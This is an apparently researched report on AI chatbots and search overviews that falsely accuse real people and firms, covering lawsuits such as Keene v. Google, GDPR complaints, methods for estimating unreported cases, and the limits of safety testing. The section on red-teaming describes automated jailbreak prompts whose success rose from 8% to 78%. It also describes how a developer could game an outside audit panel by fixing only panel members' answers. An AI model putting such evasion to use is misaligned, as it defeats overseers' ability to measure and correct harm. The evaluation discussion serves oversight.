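In *Carroll v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to exclude Humphreys' testimony because Trump's lawyers had objected ten months too late, so the verdict doesn't mean that the judge approved the method. Other judges have been stricter. Expert Witness Profiler's *Defamation Expert's Testimony on Economic Damages Excluded* describes an expert who divided a man's reputation into three "rings" (his contacts, prospective contacts and strangers) and added them up to at least $550,000 to $750,000. The court rejected the estimate because the expert had not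 explained how he valued each ring. In a case brought by an Idaho professor, the court let a public relations expert testify about negative publicity but not about whether reputational harm existed, how severe it was or how long it would last, according to Expert Witness Profiler's *Public Relations Expert's Testimony on Negative Publicity Admitted* (2026).

### Distress, safety and time

A false accusation can disrupt someone's daily life in ways that lost wages and the cost of corrections don't measure. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Freeman left her home for two months on the FBI's advice, later moved, and gave up her business and her nickname. MacIsaac described a "tangible fear" when he went on stage a few days after learning about the overview. *Google sued by Canada’s privacy watchdog over ‘right to be forgotten’* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes a person who blamed search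 results about a dropped criminal charge for social stigma, lost job opportunities and a physical assault. These cases show that the harm can be severe, but people whose cases reach court or the newspapers are probably worse affected than most.

People's distress starts when they learn about the false claim, but they may have been losing work for months before that. An audit that asks people to check AI answers about themselves could measure distress with a short standard questionnaire, such as the seven-question GAD-7 for anxiety. Participants would complete it before seeing the answers, then again one week and three months after seeing them. Comparing people who found a serious accusation with people who found only trivial errors would show how much distress the accusation added, provided the two groups were similar at the start.

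Researchers should measure harm to a person's safety by counting events such as threats, assaults, reports to the police and moves to a new home, and by recording spending on security. They should ask about fear separately, because it can stop someone from working even if nobody attacks them. Assaults may be too rare for a small study to measure.

Time is easier to measure, because people can keep a diary of the hours they spend collecting screenshots, writing to the AI company and meeting lawyers. At $30 an hour, 25 hours would be worth $750, about four times the average wage loss in the job-search example. Legal fees belong in a separate column, minus anything the other side has to repay. Researchers should also record how long the false claim stays online, because someone who gives up after a first refusal spends far fewer hours even though the claim is still there. The Aachen doctor needed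 27 days to get a court order.

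## Finding cases through complaints

Nearly all the named cases in the earlier sections became public because the misdescribed person or organisation complained. Finding errors this way takes few resources, and it turns up false statements that an audit of a few thousand names could easily miss. But researchers can't tell from complaints how many similar cases went unreported.

### How a complaint starts

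People and organisations may learn of a false answer from a customer, from a journalist or by looking themselves up, and each route reveals different cases. Complaints that start with a customer concern claims that have already cost money, as when customers told Wolf River Electric about the nonexistent lawsuit while cancelling their contracts. People who look themselves up usually type just their name, so they miss claims that appear only when someone adds "scam". Journalists mostly look up subjects who are already in the news, and they check what they read. In the Walters case, the journalist confirmed within 90 minutes that ChatGPT's embezzlement story was false, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Readers who doubt an answer are also more likely to tell the person it describes, so complaints probably over-represent answers that nobody believed.

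Whoever finds the claim should save the whole page, not just the offending sentence. In *Keene v. Google*, an American lawsuit described below, Google argues that every AI Overview carries a warning about mistakes, while the plaintiff's lawyer ran test searches and says that no warning appeared. A full-page screenshot would settle the question for at least one answer. Other things worth recording are:

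- the exact question, the product, the time and place, and whether the user was logged in
- the pages that the answer links to, saved on the same day
- the results of asking the same question another 20 times or so, including the clean answers
- the names of people who saw the claim, and anything they decided because of it
- proof that the claim is false, such as a licence or a criminal-record certificate
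- every message to the AI company and every reply, with dates

You need the answers that don't contain the claim to estimate how often it appears and to tell later whether the company has fixed it, even though those answers may seem useless to someone preparing a lawsuit.

A complaint can go to the AI company, a data protection authority or a court. The AI company can act fastest because it can change its product without anyone's permission. A data protection authority can order a correction, but the law it enforces protects living people, so a misdescribed company usually has to rely on the AI company's goodwill or sue.

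### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who lives in Norway and holds no public position, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to murder the third. In this account, the bodies were in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020, and Holmen was sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody had accused him of a crime, according to the complaint that the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) filed on his behalf. But Trondheim is his hometown, he has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the gap between two of his own. Someone who knew a little about the family might have found the answer more convincing than a stranger would.

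Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb complained to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority. noyb asked it to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, which means training it further, so that it answers accurately about Holmen. noyb also suggested a fine, and asked Datatilsynet to restrict OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation and have the company notify everyone who had received the output. To notify them, OpenAI would have to search its logs for the false answer, and the search would also show how many people had received it.

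OpenAI had changed ChatGPT by then. Dawn reported that it now searched the web and no longer described Holmen as a murderer, although noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system. The original conversation also remained available. Because the web search was part of a general update, the improvement is not evidence that Holmen's message to OpenAI had any effect.

The group noyb had directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office mostly handled sales and did not control the model. It wanted the Norwegian authority to decide the case itself, but by 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority. In November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no entry after June 2025.

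An older complaint has also been slow. Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) describes a public figure who asked ChatGPT for his birthday and repeatedly received wrong answers, an error OpenAI allegedly did not fix. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the complaint was filed in Austria in April 2024, the Austrian authority attempted conciliation in May, and OpenAI sent a reply in June that noyb considered incomplete. By January 2025 the complaint had reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows it still pending two years and five months after the filing.

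Regulators can also close a complaint without the problem being solved. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) concerns someone in the Netherlands who had asked OpenAI for a copy of their personal data, not for a correction. The person received data, objected that the system still did not make the data easily accessible, and got a further explanation. The commission then asked them to get in touch if they were dissatisfied. They did not reply, so it treated the dispute as amicably resolved, almost 23 months after the original request. A researcher who counts "resolved" complaints as corrected errors would include some complaints that people simply gave up on.

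### What the company can change

In its letters in the Dutch case, OpenAI explained why it can't simply delete everything a model has learned about a person. Unlike a search engine's data, its training data have no index of individuals. The company can search for a specific identifier, such as a verified e-mail address, but this won't find every passage about the person. In this case it found no instance of the address. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account.

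An AI company has several other options, and a false claim can survive each of them.

| Change | What it does | How the claim can return |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a stored answer | Removes one copy | The next user gets a newly written answer |
| Block a name or phrase | Stops matching text immediately | The model words the claim differently |
| Turn off AI answers for a search | Removes the claim from that search | Someone searches with other words |
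| Exclude a misleading web page | Corrects answers based on that page | The system finds a similar page |
| Fine-tune the model | Makes a correct answer more likely | Someone asks an unusual question, or a new model replaces this one |
| Filter the training data | Gives future models less to repeat | The model invents the claim |

Blocking a name also affects everyone who shares it. Binns and Edwards expect name-based filters will probably fail, so OpenAI would struggle to guarantee that an offending statement never reappears.

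Filtering names out of training data may do more for privacy than for accuracy. OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it now uses a tool to mask identifying details about private individuals in training data while keeping information of public interest about public figures, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). A model that has never seen Holmen's name can't reveal his address, but it can still falsely describe him as a murderer. The regulators found that OpenAI had not met Canadian accuracy requirements with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models they examined. OpenAI confirmed that it had never assessed how accurate those models were about individuals in general, so it could not have known what share of the errors about individuals people were reporting.

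### The rights to rectification and erasure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when a company has processed it unlawfully. A company normally has one month to respond to a request. Binns and Edwards consider these rights potentially more useful than libel law, which focuses on damages and does less to prevent further false answers.

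People disagree about what there is to correct. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and no single one stores the sentence "Holmen killed his sons". Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that such a model contains no personal data, so people can use their rights against a system's inputs and outputs but not against the model itself. But noyb considers an improved answer insufficient if the model still holds the false data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. Binns and Edwards mention the possibility that the right to erasure extends to deleting an entire model.

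This dispute matters less for some errors than for others. If an appeal court has quashed a conviction, the conviction may still appear in thousands of training documents, and a company could look for them. The murders attributed to Holmen probably appeared in none, because the model seems to have invented the story when he asked. Erasing training data would then change nothing, and the only practical test of a correction is how often the claim still appears in answers. An auditor should run that test with web search on and off, since a model that gives correct answers only with search could repeat the false claim if the search fails.

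No court or regulator has settled the matter. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several violations, including a breach of the accuracy principle (Chiara, 2025). PPC Land reports that an Italian court later annulled the fine because the authority had no power to issue the decision, so the judges did not rule on the questions about ChatGPT itself. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period.

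### Keene v. Google

James Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he helped the FBI gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's memoir about this became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

He alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for his net worth saw AI Overviews stating that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. A search for whether he was still alive returned an overview stating that he was serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Every overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false claims. The life sentence is probably Hall's, which would make this another case of entity confusion.

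Keene says he complained to Google on 27 May, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised each time and blamed an AI error. He sued, and Google asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss the case. On 14 September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let the claims about the life sentences go ahead, but not a claim about an overview that described Keene as convicted of drug trafficking. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes much of the decision. Google relied on its warning about mistakes, but the judge could not consider it at this stage because the two sides disagree about whether it appeared. Google also argued that users could have checked the Wikipedia link. The judge answered that an ordinary person who searches for someone's net worth wants facts and has no reason to doubt the overview, and that a citation makes further research seem unnecessary. He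 distinguished the case from Walters's, in which the journalist chose to use a chatbot and knew from experience that it made things up.

As in Starbuck's lawsuit, the ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true, including those about the complaints and apologies. The complaints could matter because Keene counts as a limited public figure and must therefore prove actual malice. An apology for a specific error would be good evidence that Google knew about it.

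Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI lawsuits, it adds four statements from 2026:

| Date | Alleged statement in an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| 15 June | He is serving life without parole in Butner |
| 8 July | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September | He is a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
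| 28 September | He received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

Keene says he never sold guns, never faced weapons charges and was not a kingpin. He also says the statements were accessible to tens of millions of users daily, but that is the size of Google's audience, not the number of people who looked him up. The amended complaint puts the minimum damages at $2.5 million on its first page and apparently at $250 million later, with no explanation for the difference.

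English courts have also had difficulty deciding whether a complaint makes Google liable. Binns and Edwards describe a 2009 case in which Google's search results attached words like "scam" to a business's services. The judge decided that Google had not published the words and was not liable even after the business complained, partly because it had no simple way to stop them from reappearing. The Court of Appeal later took a stricter view of material that Google hosts, holding that Google could become its publisher once notified. According to ASIS International, the Munich publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the overviews. The publishers did not need to rely on that notice to show that Google was responsible, because the court treated the text as Google's own from the start.

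### Recurrence after notice

Keene's allegations suggest a useful measure that requires no estimate of readers or lost sales:

recurrence after notice = answers containing the claim after notice / all answers collected after notice

An auditor could collect 100 answers to a fixed set of searches on the day of the complaint and again after 7, 30, 90 and 365 days. If the false claim appears in 15 of the first 100 answers and none of the second 100, it could still appear in up to about 3% of answers. A company that checks only five answers could easily miss the claim and close the complaint without having changed anything.

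The Butner claim shows why a year of follow-up is worthwhile. Its two dated appearances, on 27 June 2025 and 15 June 2026, are 353 days apart. If the claim was absent in between, an auditor who stopped checking after 90 days would have recorded a successful correction.

Repeats of the original claim should be counted separately from new errors about the same person. Only the first of the four statements from 2026 repeats something that Keene says he reported in 2025. The statements about guns are new, and "kingpin" exaggerates a drug conspiracy that he did plead guilty to. Counting all four as repeats would suggest that Google failed to act on complaints that Keene may not have made yet. The last three should still be counted as new errors, because a company may keep removing single sentences without fixing the mix-up that produces them.

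Low recurrence after complaints doesn't prove that complaining works, because general updates also remove false claims. An auditor could test whether it does by taking 200 minor errors from an audit, such as wrong opening hours, and reporting a random 100 immediately and the rest a month later. If 40 of the reported errors and 70 of the unreported ones remained after a month, reporting would have removed about 30 of every 100 reported errors, with a margin of error of 13. Serious accusations don't belong in this experiment because it would be wrong to delay reporting them.

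### How few people complain

The best figures on complaint rates come from other kinds of harm. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases. Only about 5% complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints, so an agency that relied on official complaints alone would miss about 95% of cases.

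Drug side effects are similarly under-reported, even though doctors have standard forms for reporting them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The median was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions.

Fraud victims and doctors often notice that something has gone wrong. Most misdescribed parties never do, which adds a step:

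share reported = share who find out × share of those who complain

If 10% of misdescribed people find out (an invented figure) and 5% of those go to an authority, the authority hears of one case in 200. Thirty complaints would then represent 6,000 cases. If instead half find out and 45% of those complain, thirty complaints would represent only about 130 cases. Nobody has measured either share for AI answers, so multiplying a complaint count by a reporting rate from another field is little better than a guess.

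Complaints can still establish that an error occurs, and the number of verified complaints is a minimum for the number of cases. Auditors can also use complaints to decide where to look. If a doctor complains that an AI system confused them with a namesake who was convicted of a crime, an auditor could check the system's answers about every registered doctor who has such a namesake. Drug regulators similarly treat reports of side effects as a reason to investigate.

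Trends in complaints are harder to interpret. If a newspaper writes about Holmen and complaints to OpenAI double the next month, more people may have looked themselves up. A company with an easy complaint form will also appear to make more mistakes than one whose form is hard to find. Lawsuits are an even smaller sample. Reason's *Large Libel Models* describes two cases as the eighth and ninth of their kind in American courts. The small number of lawsuits could mean that serious misdescription is rare, or that hardly anyone who suffers it both finds out and can afford a lawyer.

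### Estimating the unreported cases from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose an AI company has a list of 60 misdescribed people and a data protection authority has a list of 40, with eight people on both. The company's list includes eight of the authority's 40 cases, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all cases, the total is 60 / 0.20 = 300. The Chapman estimator adjusts this calculation for small numbers:

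N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (61 × 41) / 9 − 1 ≈ 277

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both. The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 8 = 92 different people, so the estimate implies that about 185 others are on neither list. The estimate's 95% range is wide, from about 180 to 480, because it depends on an overlap of only eight people.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. This is usually false for complaints. A well-known person with a lawyer is more likely than a plumber to discover a false answer and complain to both the company and the authority. The next table shows an invented population that produces the same two lists.

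| | True cases | Company's list | Authority's list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent people | 50 | 20 | 18 | 7 |
| Everyone else | 1,000 | 40 | 22 | 1 |
| Total | 1,050 | 60 | 40 | 8 |

The true total is 1,050, almost four times the estimate. Seven of the eight matches are prominent people, who make up less than 5% of the cases. These seven matches enlarge the overlap, so the lists seem to cover much more of the population than they do. Even the upper end of the 95% range is less than half the true total, because the range allows for chance but not for this bias.

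Estimating the two groups separately helps. It gives about 49 prominent people, which is nearly right, and about 470 others. The total of roughly 520 is still only half the true number, because a single match gives very little information about the size of the second group.

Published lists of AI errors have the same problem. Binns and Edwards and the law firm Quinn Emanuel both discuss Jeffery Battle and Mark Walters, presumably because the two men sued and attracted attention. Two public incident databases would also be a poor choice, since they draw on the same news coverage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses one media article to represent each entry from three such databases.

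Other problems make the estimate too high. If people who sue don't contact an authority, a list of lawsuits and a list of complaints will overlap too little. Failing to recognise the same person on both lists has the same effect. If ten people are on both lists but two are missed because their names are spelled differently, the estimate rises from 226 to 277. Authorities often remove names before publishing a case, so outsiders may be unable to match the lists at all.

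A third list, such as one from consumer groups, would let an analyst check whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others and adjust for it. But people who never learn that an AI misdescribed them can't appear on any complaint list, so adding more lists can't account for them. The estimate of 277 is at best the number of people who might have complained.

An audit of randomly chosen names avoids this because it can find people who don't know they have been misdescribed. Suppose an audit finds 40 people with a false claim against them, and the company's records show that two of them had complained. The complaint rate is 5%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 17%. If serious accusations affect one name in 1,000, an audit would have to check about 40,000 names to find 40 cases. It would need fewer names for more common errors.

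### What a complaint log should contain

AI companies could make complaints much more useful by publishing a log with one row per complaint. Each row should have a case number and general categories rather than names and accusations, because publishing those would spread the false claims further.

| Field | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Date and channel of the complaint | Shows delays, and whether a new form caused a rise in complaints |
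| Product, model version and country | Lets auditors repeat the test |
| Person or organisation, with size or occupation group | Shows who complains and who is missing |
| Type of claim and likely cause | Separates accusations of crime from wrong opening hours, and entity confusion from invention |
| How the party found out | Helps to estimate how many never do |
| Share of test answers with the claim, and number of tests | Shows how common the claim was |
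| Number of stored answers with the claim | Gives a minimum for exposure |
| Decision, reason, and date and type of change | Shows which corrections the company tried |
| Recurrence after 30, 90 and 365 days | Shows which corrections lasted |
| Earlier complaints about the same party | Shows whether a new error replaced the old one |

The log should include complaints that the company rejected, because otherwise it could improve its record by rejecting more of them. Complaints that lapsed when someone stopped replying need a category separate from confirmed corrections. The company should also publish how many answers about named people and organisations it produces, so readers can tell whether complaints are rising faster than use.

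To use capture–recapture, researchers need to match the log with other lists. The company and the data protection authorities could convert each name into a code using the same secret key, and an independent body without the key could count the matches. If the codes were made without a key, anybody could convert a telephone directory into codes and look up who had complained.

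## Why testing before release seldom finds these harms

By the time anyone complains about a false answer, somebody has read it. An AI company could prevent the harm by finding the error before release, and the large developers test their models for harmful output. But they mostly test whether a model will help people do something bad, and a misdescription usually appears in a polite answer to a reasonable question.

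### How red-teaming works

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output, usually before release. The tester needs a list of forbidden content, prompts that might provoke it, and a human or automated grader to decide whether each answer breaks the rules.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, does this on a large scale. It covers 12 categories, including violent crime, privacy and defamation. The English version has over 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half of them, and the rest are secret so that nobody can train a model to pass. The prompts imitate two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user, one who asks for harmful material outright and one who adds an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. A group of language models grades the answers, and people check a small share of the grades. The score is the percentage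 of answers that break the rules.

Leading models do well on this test. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several earned "Good" or "Very Good", and "Very Good" means fewer than half as many violations as a reference system. All the models did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Programs can write such attacks too. In a preliminary study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval used software that repeatedly improved its prompts, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. This kind of software needs a grader to judge each answer so that it can identify which prompts worked. If the grader can't detect a false statement about a plumber, the software can't find the questions that produce one.

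### What the system cards report

Developers publish test results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's August update, covers eight kinds of forbidden content: violent wrongdoing, non-violent wrongdoing, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content, and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI based the test prompts on difficult real conversations. The share of tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, avoided forbidden content ranged from 76.5% for gore to 99.7% for non-violent wrongdoing.

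None of the eight categories covers defamation or false statements about real people. OpenAI may test for these without publishing the results.

A false claim that someone was convicted of a crime would count in a separate part of the card that covers factual errors. OpenAI tested for these with three sets of prompts: conversations with many factual claims, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access looked for mistakes in the answers. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's on all three sets. The card doesn't give a separate figure for errors about named people or organisations.

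For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI also measured whether the model repeated errors that users had reported. Astra was much less likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test covers only errors that users noticed.

Other developers also focus on how a model handles sensitive requests. Anthropic says its standard safety evaluations for Claude Mythos 5.1 cover requests that touch on its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity.

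### Defamation on the hazard lists

AILuminate does have a rule against defamation, which covers answers that are "verifiably false and likely to injure the reputation of a living person". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives almost the same definition for Llama Guard 4, a 2025 classifier that developers can use to screen users' questions and a chatbot's answers. Both definitions leave out companies, so the false claims about Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers would not count.

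AILuminate's defamation prompts, like the rest of its prompts, simulate malicious or vulnerable users. Such a user might ask for an article accusing a senator of taking bribes. A good model should refuse, and the test can measure whether it does. But a homeowner who asks whether a solar company is reliable should get an answer, and the test would have to check whether that answer is true. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) quotes MLCommons' Peter Mattson, who says the benchmark covers hazards from users or to users. That description leaves out harm to a misdescribed solar company, because the homeowner means no harm and the company isn't a user.

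AILuminate's defamation grade also includes other kinds of violation and leaves out some defamation, because the benchmark files every violation under the category of the prompt. The grade gets worse when a defamation prompt produces advice on committing fraud, but not when a prompt about drugs produces a false accusation.

Llama Guard 4 receives a list of rules and a conversation, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" with the numbers of any broken rules. It doesn't look anything up. In its model card, which project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reproduces, Meta warns that judging defamation may require factual, up-to-date knowledge. Meta recommends more complex systems for uses where this matters a lot.

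According to the same card, the classifier caught 69% of harmful English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. These are averages over 13 categories, with no separate figure for defamation. The classifier could have caught no defamation and still reached 69% by averaging 75% in the other 12 categories.

### Why a false sentence passes

"The firm's licence expired in March" may be true of one plumber and false of another, but a classifier that sees only the text has to treat both cases the same way. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 such accusations, 50 of them false. A classifier that flags 80% of them, unable to tell which are false, removes about 40 false accusations and 760 true ones. Making it stricter or more lenient doesn't help, because it still removes 19 true accusations for every false one. The classifier will probably do better with famous people, because it is itself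 a language model and has learned something about them.

Human graders have the same difficulty. AILuminate's guidelines tell them to assume benign intent when an answer is truly ambiguous. Three people voted on each answer MLCommons used to train its automatic graders, but a vote doesn't help if none of the three has heard of the plumber.

A grader with web access can check more, but it may find the same misleading pages as the model it is grading. The search about the Munich publisher led to a law firm's warning about another company, and a careless grader could take that warning as confirmation.

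The questions in the known cases were mostly ordinary, and a tester would have needed quite specific knowledge to recognise the answers as false.

| Misdescribed party | Subject of the question | What a tester would have needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| James Keene | His net worth | That he is not in prison |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Who he is | Facts about a private family |
| Wolf River Electric | Lawsuits against the company | That the state had never sued it |
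| The Aachen doctor | His name and "suspension" | How he came to leave his post in June 2026 |

The test may also stop too early in the conversation. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark covers only exchanges of one prompt and one answer. In the Walters case, ChatGPT added detail to its invented lawsuit when the journalist asked further questions.

Even a tester with the right name, question and facts could test too early. Before June 2026, nobody could have tested how an AI system would describe the Aachen doctor's departure, because he hadn't left yet. Web pages also change. The Reddit thread that repeated the claim about Wolf River dates from February 2025, so a test in January 2025 could not have shown how a system would use it.

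OpenAI runs its tests for forbidden content on the model without the safeguards of the finished product. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses in the model, but a misdescription can also come from the search engine that supplies the pages. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested the accusing question.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide safety evaluation into three layers. For the claim about Wolf River, they would ask different questions:

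- **Capability:** how often does the system produce the false claim?
- **Human interaction:** do homeowners believe it and cancel their contracts?
- **Systemic impact:** what do many such answers do to small firms, or to people's trust in what they read?

Grading transcripts covers the first layer. Weidinger and colleagues consider such tests essential but insufficient, because harm also depends on who uses the system, why and in what circumstances. They collected the evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found few at the other two layers. Researchers have since run second-layer experiments on trust and purchases, but nearly all the tests in OpenAI's August card are still at the first layer.

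Misdescribed parties don't fit neatly into this scheme. The second layer covers people who use a system or see its output, and the misdescribed party does neither. Its losses would appear at the third layer, where most of the examples are large effects, such as those on employment or trust in the media. But Weidinger and colleagues also point out that a harm too small to detect in single conversations can become visible at this layer. An example would be four thousand firms each losing $150 a month.

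A developer could do some of the second-layer work before release, for example by showing people a false answer about an invented firm and recording how many still choose the firm. Most third-layer work has to wait until people use the product, though Weidinger and colleagues suggest that forecasts and experience with similar technologies can give an early idea of its effects.

### Lower error rates

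Developers can reply that errors are becoming rarer. If a 60% drop in errors applied equally to false accusations, only four in ten would remain. But if people also asked 2.5 times as many questions, the number of false accusations would stay the same.

The drop may also differ between trivial and serious errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in a test, of which 990 are trivial and 10 are false accusations of crime. A new model that makes 600 fewer trivial errors but still makes 10 false accusations has a 60% lower error rate.

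Checking accusations against web pages should help more. In the Munich and Wolf River cases, and in Keene's according to his lawsuit, the system searched the web and cited pages that did not contain the accusation. Before showing a serious accusation, a system could check that at least one page makes it about the same person or company. Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews suggests that software can do this fairly reliably, and such a check would probably have stopped the worst claims in all three cases. It would still let through a false claim repeated in a Reddit thread, or a conviction that a court has since quashed, but it seems the most promising change because it targets the few sentences that can ruin someone.

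A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer when it is unsure. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, b the value of a correct answer and c the cost of a wrong one, the model should answer only when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or

p > c / (b + c)

Suppose a correct answer about a firm is worth $1 to the user and a wrong one costs the user $4. The model should then answer only if it is more than 80% sure. If the wrong answer also costs the firm $45, the total cost rises to $49, and the model should answer only if it is more than 98% sure. A developer who considers only users will therefore set the confidence threshold too low.

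A higher threshold works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If a system assigns 99% confidence to the false claim that Jeffery Battle is the convicted terrorist, the claim will pass even the stricter threshold.

### Refusing to discuss people

A developer could avoid many errors by training its model not to discuss private people. Apertus mostly declined to discuss them in its defamation test and got a good result. A refusal also never counts as a violation on AILuminate, although the benchmark's rules forbid developers from tuning a model to refuse the topics it tests.

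Refusal seems right for someone like Holmen, since few private people lose anything if a chatbot won't discuss them. It helps less with Keene, Starbuck or MacIsaac, whom the public has good reasons to look up. The system must also distinguish a private person from a politician with the same name. A refusal worded as "I can't discuss this person's criminal record" also suggests that the person has one.

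Small firms have more to lose from a refusal, because they need customers to find them. Suppose false claims cost one firm in 1,000 the $10,800 a month from the kitchen example, and an AI company prevents this by never naming any of the 1,000. The policy costs these firms more than it saves them if the average firm loses more than $10.80 a month, which is one lost sale every 62 years at a margin of $8,000 per kitchen. Large firms would pick up many of these sales, so the loss to society would be smaller, but a policy meant to protect small firms would send their customers to bigger rivals.

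Current tests for excessive refusal probably miss this harm. OpenAI and Anthropic check whether their models refuse harmless requests on sensitive topics. A request for a kitchen fitter in a small town isn't sensitive, and a model that lists three national chains in response hasn't refused it.

Anyone who tests for misdescription should report how many names the system described as well as how many it got wrong. Suppose system A describes 900 out of 1,000 firms and makes a serious false claim about two of them, while system B describes 200 and makes a serious false claim about one. System B misdescribes half as many firms, but it gets 0.5% of the firms it describes wrong, compared with about 0.2% for system A, so a firm it describes is at greater risk.

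### Tests that would find more

Developers could test for entity confusion before release without researching anyone. A tester would pick pairs of similarly named companies from a register and invent an accusation against one company in each pair. The tester would then ask the model about the other company and supply search results that include the accusation. Because the tester invented the accusation, they would know that any answer attaching it to the other company is false. Running the test on a closed system would keep the invented accusations from reaching the public.

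Half the questions should be neutral and half should contain an accusing word such as "scam". If the model transfers the accusation in 5 of 1,000 answers to neutral questions and 30 of 1,000 answers to accusing ones, the developer learns that accusing wording makes the transfer six times as common.

OpenAI's test of whether a model repeats a reported error could also include complaints from misdescribed people and organisations. Each confirmed complaint would become a permanent test question, and every new model would have to answer it many times before release. A developer should publish the results for serious claims about people and organisations separately from those for other factual errors.

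Neither of these tests can catch errors that depend on later events or new web pages. To find those errors, an outside body could maintain a panel of, say, 2,000 people and firms who agree to provide documents about themselves. The panel should include obscure names and people who share a name with a criminal. Every week, software would ask the live product the same four questions about each member, with web search turned on, and compare the 8,000 answers with the documents. A person would review any serious claim that the documents don't support.

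If a false claim about a member appears in 15% of answers, and answers are independent, the panel has a 48% chance of catching it in the first week and a 93% chance within four weeks. The panel would directly protect only its own members, but if false claims rose suddenly after an update, the developer would know that other people were probably affected too.

A developer could cheat by correcting only the answers about panel members, whose names would appear in its logs every week even if the list were secret. The outside body should therefore replace some members every few months and check whether the product describes the old ones much more accurately than the new ones.

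## Why incident databases record few of these harms

Developers could still learn from a harm that another developer's tests missed if someone recorded it publicly. In aviation, for example, investigators publish detailed reports on crashes and near misses, and commercial flying has become much safer over the decades. Several organisations now keep AI incident databases, which are public catalogues of reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. These databases contain thousands of entries, but very few misdescriptions are likely to reach them.

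### The main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) was inspired by a public list of known software security flaws. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide which ones describe an incident. The database had just over 750 incidents when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 in 2026. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also uses human reviewers. Popchanovska and colleagues took 1,478 entries from it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects cases automatically.

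| Database | Incidents | How cases arrive | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | 1,460 | Contributors submit reports and editors review them | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated |
| AIAAIC | 1,478 | People submit and review public reports | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 | Language models sort news articles | An event or series of events in which AI leads to one of four types of harm |

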